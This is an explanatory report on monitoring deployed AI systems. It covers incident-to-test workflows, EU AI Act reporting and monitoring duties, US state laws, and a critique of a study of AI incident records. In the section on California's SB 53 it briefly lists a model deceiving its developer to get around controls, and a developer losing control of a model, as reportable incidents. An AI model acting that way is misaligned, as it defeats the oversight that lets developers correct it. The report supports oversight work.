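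There is little evidence on how often a monitoring team should review its data and methods. Sidhu and colleagues suggest recalibrating thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after every major change to the system. A team could count failures weekly, have its analysts and investigators meet monthly, and remeasure its classifier's errors quarterly and after each model update. It should review severe single cases without waiting for the next scheduled review.

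#### Turning an incident into a test

Once the team understands a failure, it can add a test for that failure to the company's pre-release checks. For the user who claimed to be a nurse and pasted in a prescription, the team would remove personal details and recreate the conversation up to the dangerous reply. It would then run the old model on the recreated conversation many times. If the old model never fails, the recreation has lost something that mattered, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions.

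Next, the team varies the medicine, the wording and the language, so that a model can't pass by learning one conversation. It hides some of the variations from the people who train the model. Before seeing the results, the company has to decide how low the new model's failure rate must be for release, and it has to do enough runs to show that the rate is that low. As with the fix for closed lanes, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs without a failure. The company should also keep counting failures in real use, because the test covers only the variations that the team thought of.

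### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 covers these models and, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, includes a duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The law firm adds that, according to the European Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that the duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

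Developers of these models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a form, published in November 2025, that follows the code's commitment on incident reports. The code also calls for developers to collect and analyse usage data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it sets no method for the analysis.

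For high-risk systems, incident case studies and usage data come under different articles of the EU AI Act. *Article 72*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This data can come from the businesses that use the system or from other sources. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

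The European Commission's *Article 73* page generally gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The company can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company could hardly assess the risk properly without asking how often the same situation arises, but the article doesn't require it to calculate a rate.

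#### When the European rules apply

Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but amendments published on EUR-Lex postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what those systems must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires companies to monitor compliance with rules that don't yet apply, so it probably has little practical effect in December 2026. The same is likely true of Article 73.

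Systems already in use by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company's hiring system from 2026 could therefore remain outside both articles as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

#### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

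- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

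California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the state's definition, a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would probably not count, and neither would the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, which injured nobody. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in that it includes any death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. But it leaves out near misses, while California's rule on deception covers some behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

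New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The article describes Illinois's SB 315, which starts at the same time, as a similar law, so Illinois probably relies on incident reports too. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Those auditors could ask whether a developer compares its incidents with its usage data.

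| Rule | Incident reports | Usage data | Duty to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | Yes | Not under the reporting duty | None stated |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Collection and analysis | No method set |
| EU Article 72 | No | Collection and analysis | No method set |
| EU Article 73 | Yes | No | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | None stated |

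Where the European rules require usage data, the company analyses it internally and doesn't have to publish statistics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but regulators may struggle to see patterns across reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports about models and reports about high-risk systems go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to consolidate or publish them.

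### Looking for monitoring in news reports

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to find out how often the monitoring that such rules call for exists when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases outside the study's scope. They then used software to search the entries and attached reports for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, European data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework.

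Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1% of the 480 incidents. The company's own monitoring had detected the problem in only 24 incidents, and the rest came out through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. They rated 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with the EU rules, compared with 5.3% of the other 456.

The method guarantees part of that contrast. To decide whether a company had monitored its system, the software searched for words about monitoring and checked how the incident was detected. An entry that lists the company's own monitoring as the means of detection therefore contains evidence of monitoring by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues report that the difference is too large to be chance, but a significance test can't correct for this overlap. They warn that 24 cases is a small sample, that companies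 with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly.

The 77.1% has a different weakness. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to ask whether the software's maker kept a monitoring plan, and the maker may not answer. Suppose that half of all companies monitor their systems, and that news stories mention the monitoring in 10% of the cases where it exists and never where it doesn't. A story that says nothing about monitoring then lowers the probability that the company monitored only from 50% to 47%. If an official investigation would have mentioned existing monitoring 90% of the time, its silence would lower the probability to 9%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

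Mumtaz and colleagues partly recognise this problem, classifying 92.2% of the 219 incidents relevant to data protection law as having insufficient evidence. But they describe the 77.1% as non-compliance with Article 72, although the public record is much the same. That figure can't be a rate of lawbreaking, because nearly all the incidents happened before the article took effect and many probably fall outside its scope. The study is better evidence that public accounts rarely describe monitoring than that companies rarely do it. To measure how often companies monitor their systems, an auditor would have to ask a random sample of them for their monitoring plans and logs.

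### What a combined report should contain

A report that combines cases with usage data should let a reader check how each conclusion depends on both. Sidhu and colleagues' form helps with the cases. It links initial, follow-up and final reports, and records whether dates and numbers are known, estimated or unknown. It records how many people the incident affected but not how many could have been affected (the exposure), so a team has to add that number. The table shows what else to include, with illustrative examples based on the chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

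| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a failure, with borderline cases and any changes | A dose that could cause serious injury, even if the user didn't take it |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities for harm, and who is missing from it | 10 million conversations in the company's own app, with none from other companies' products |
| Classifier error | Precision, recall, and how the team measured them | 41 real failures in 500 flags; none in 5,000 unflagged conversations, which still allows for almost 6,000 missed failures |
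| Choice of cases | The rule, the number of each kind, and any replacements | 20 cases under a plan written beforehand, with one replaced because its log was incomplete |
| Search | Which records, which dates, and which method | All conversations since March that mention a medicine and a pasted document |
| Contradictions | Where the sources disagree, and what the team did about it | Users gave a thumbs-up to most of the failures they rated, so the team read those conversations |
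| Blind spots | What neither source could show | Whether users took the dose, and failures in conversations the company had deleted |

The report should give the estimate as a range, along with the assumption that affects it most, which in this example is the classifier's recall.

Blind spots are easy to leave out of a report because they produce no findings. To identify them, the team can trace an imagined failure from the user's screen to the final report and ask at each step how it could go unreported. A user might follow the advice and never come back, a pharmacy might not pass on a complaint, or the classifier might not work in the user's language. For each of these, the team can name who might hold the missing evidence and record whether anyone has asked for it.
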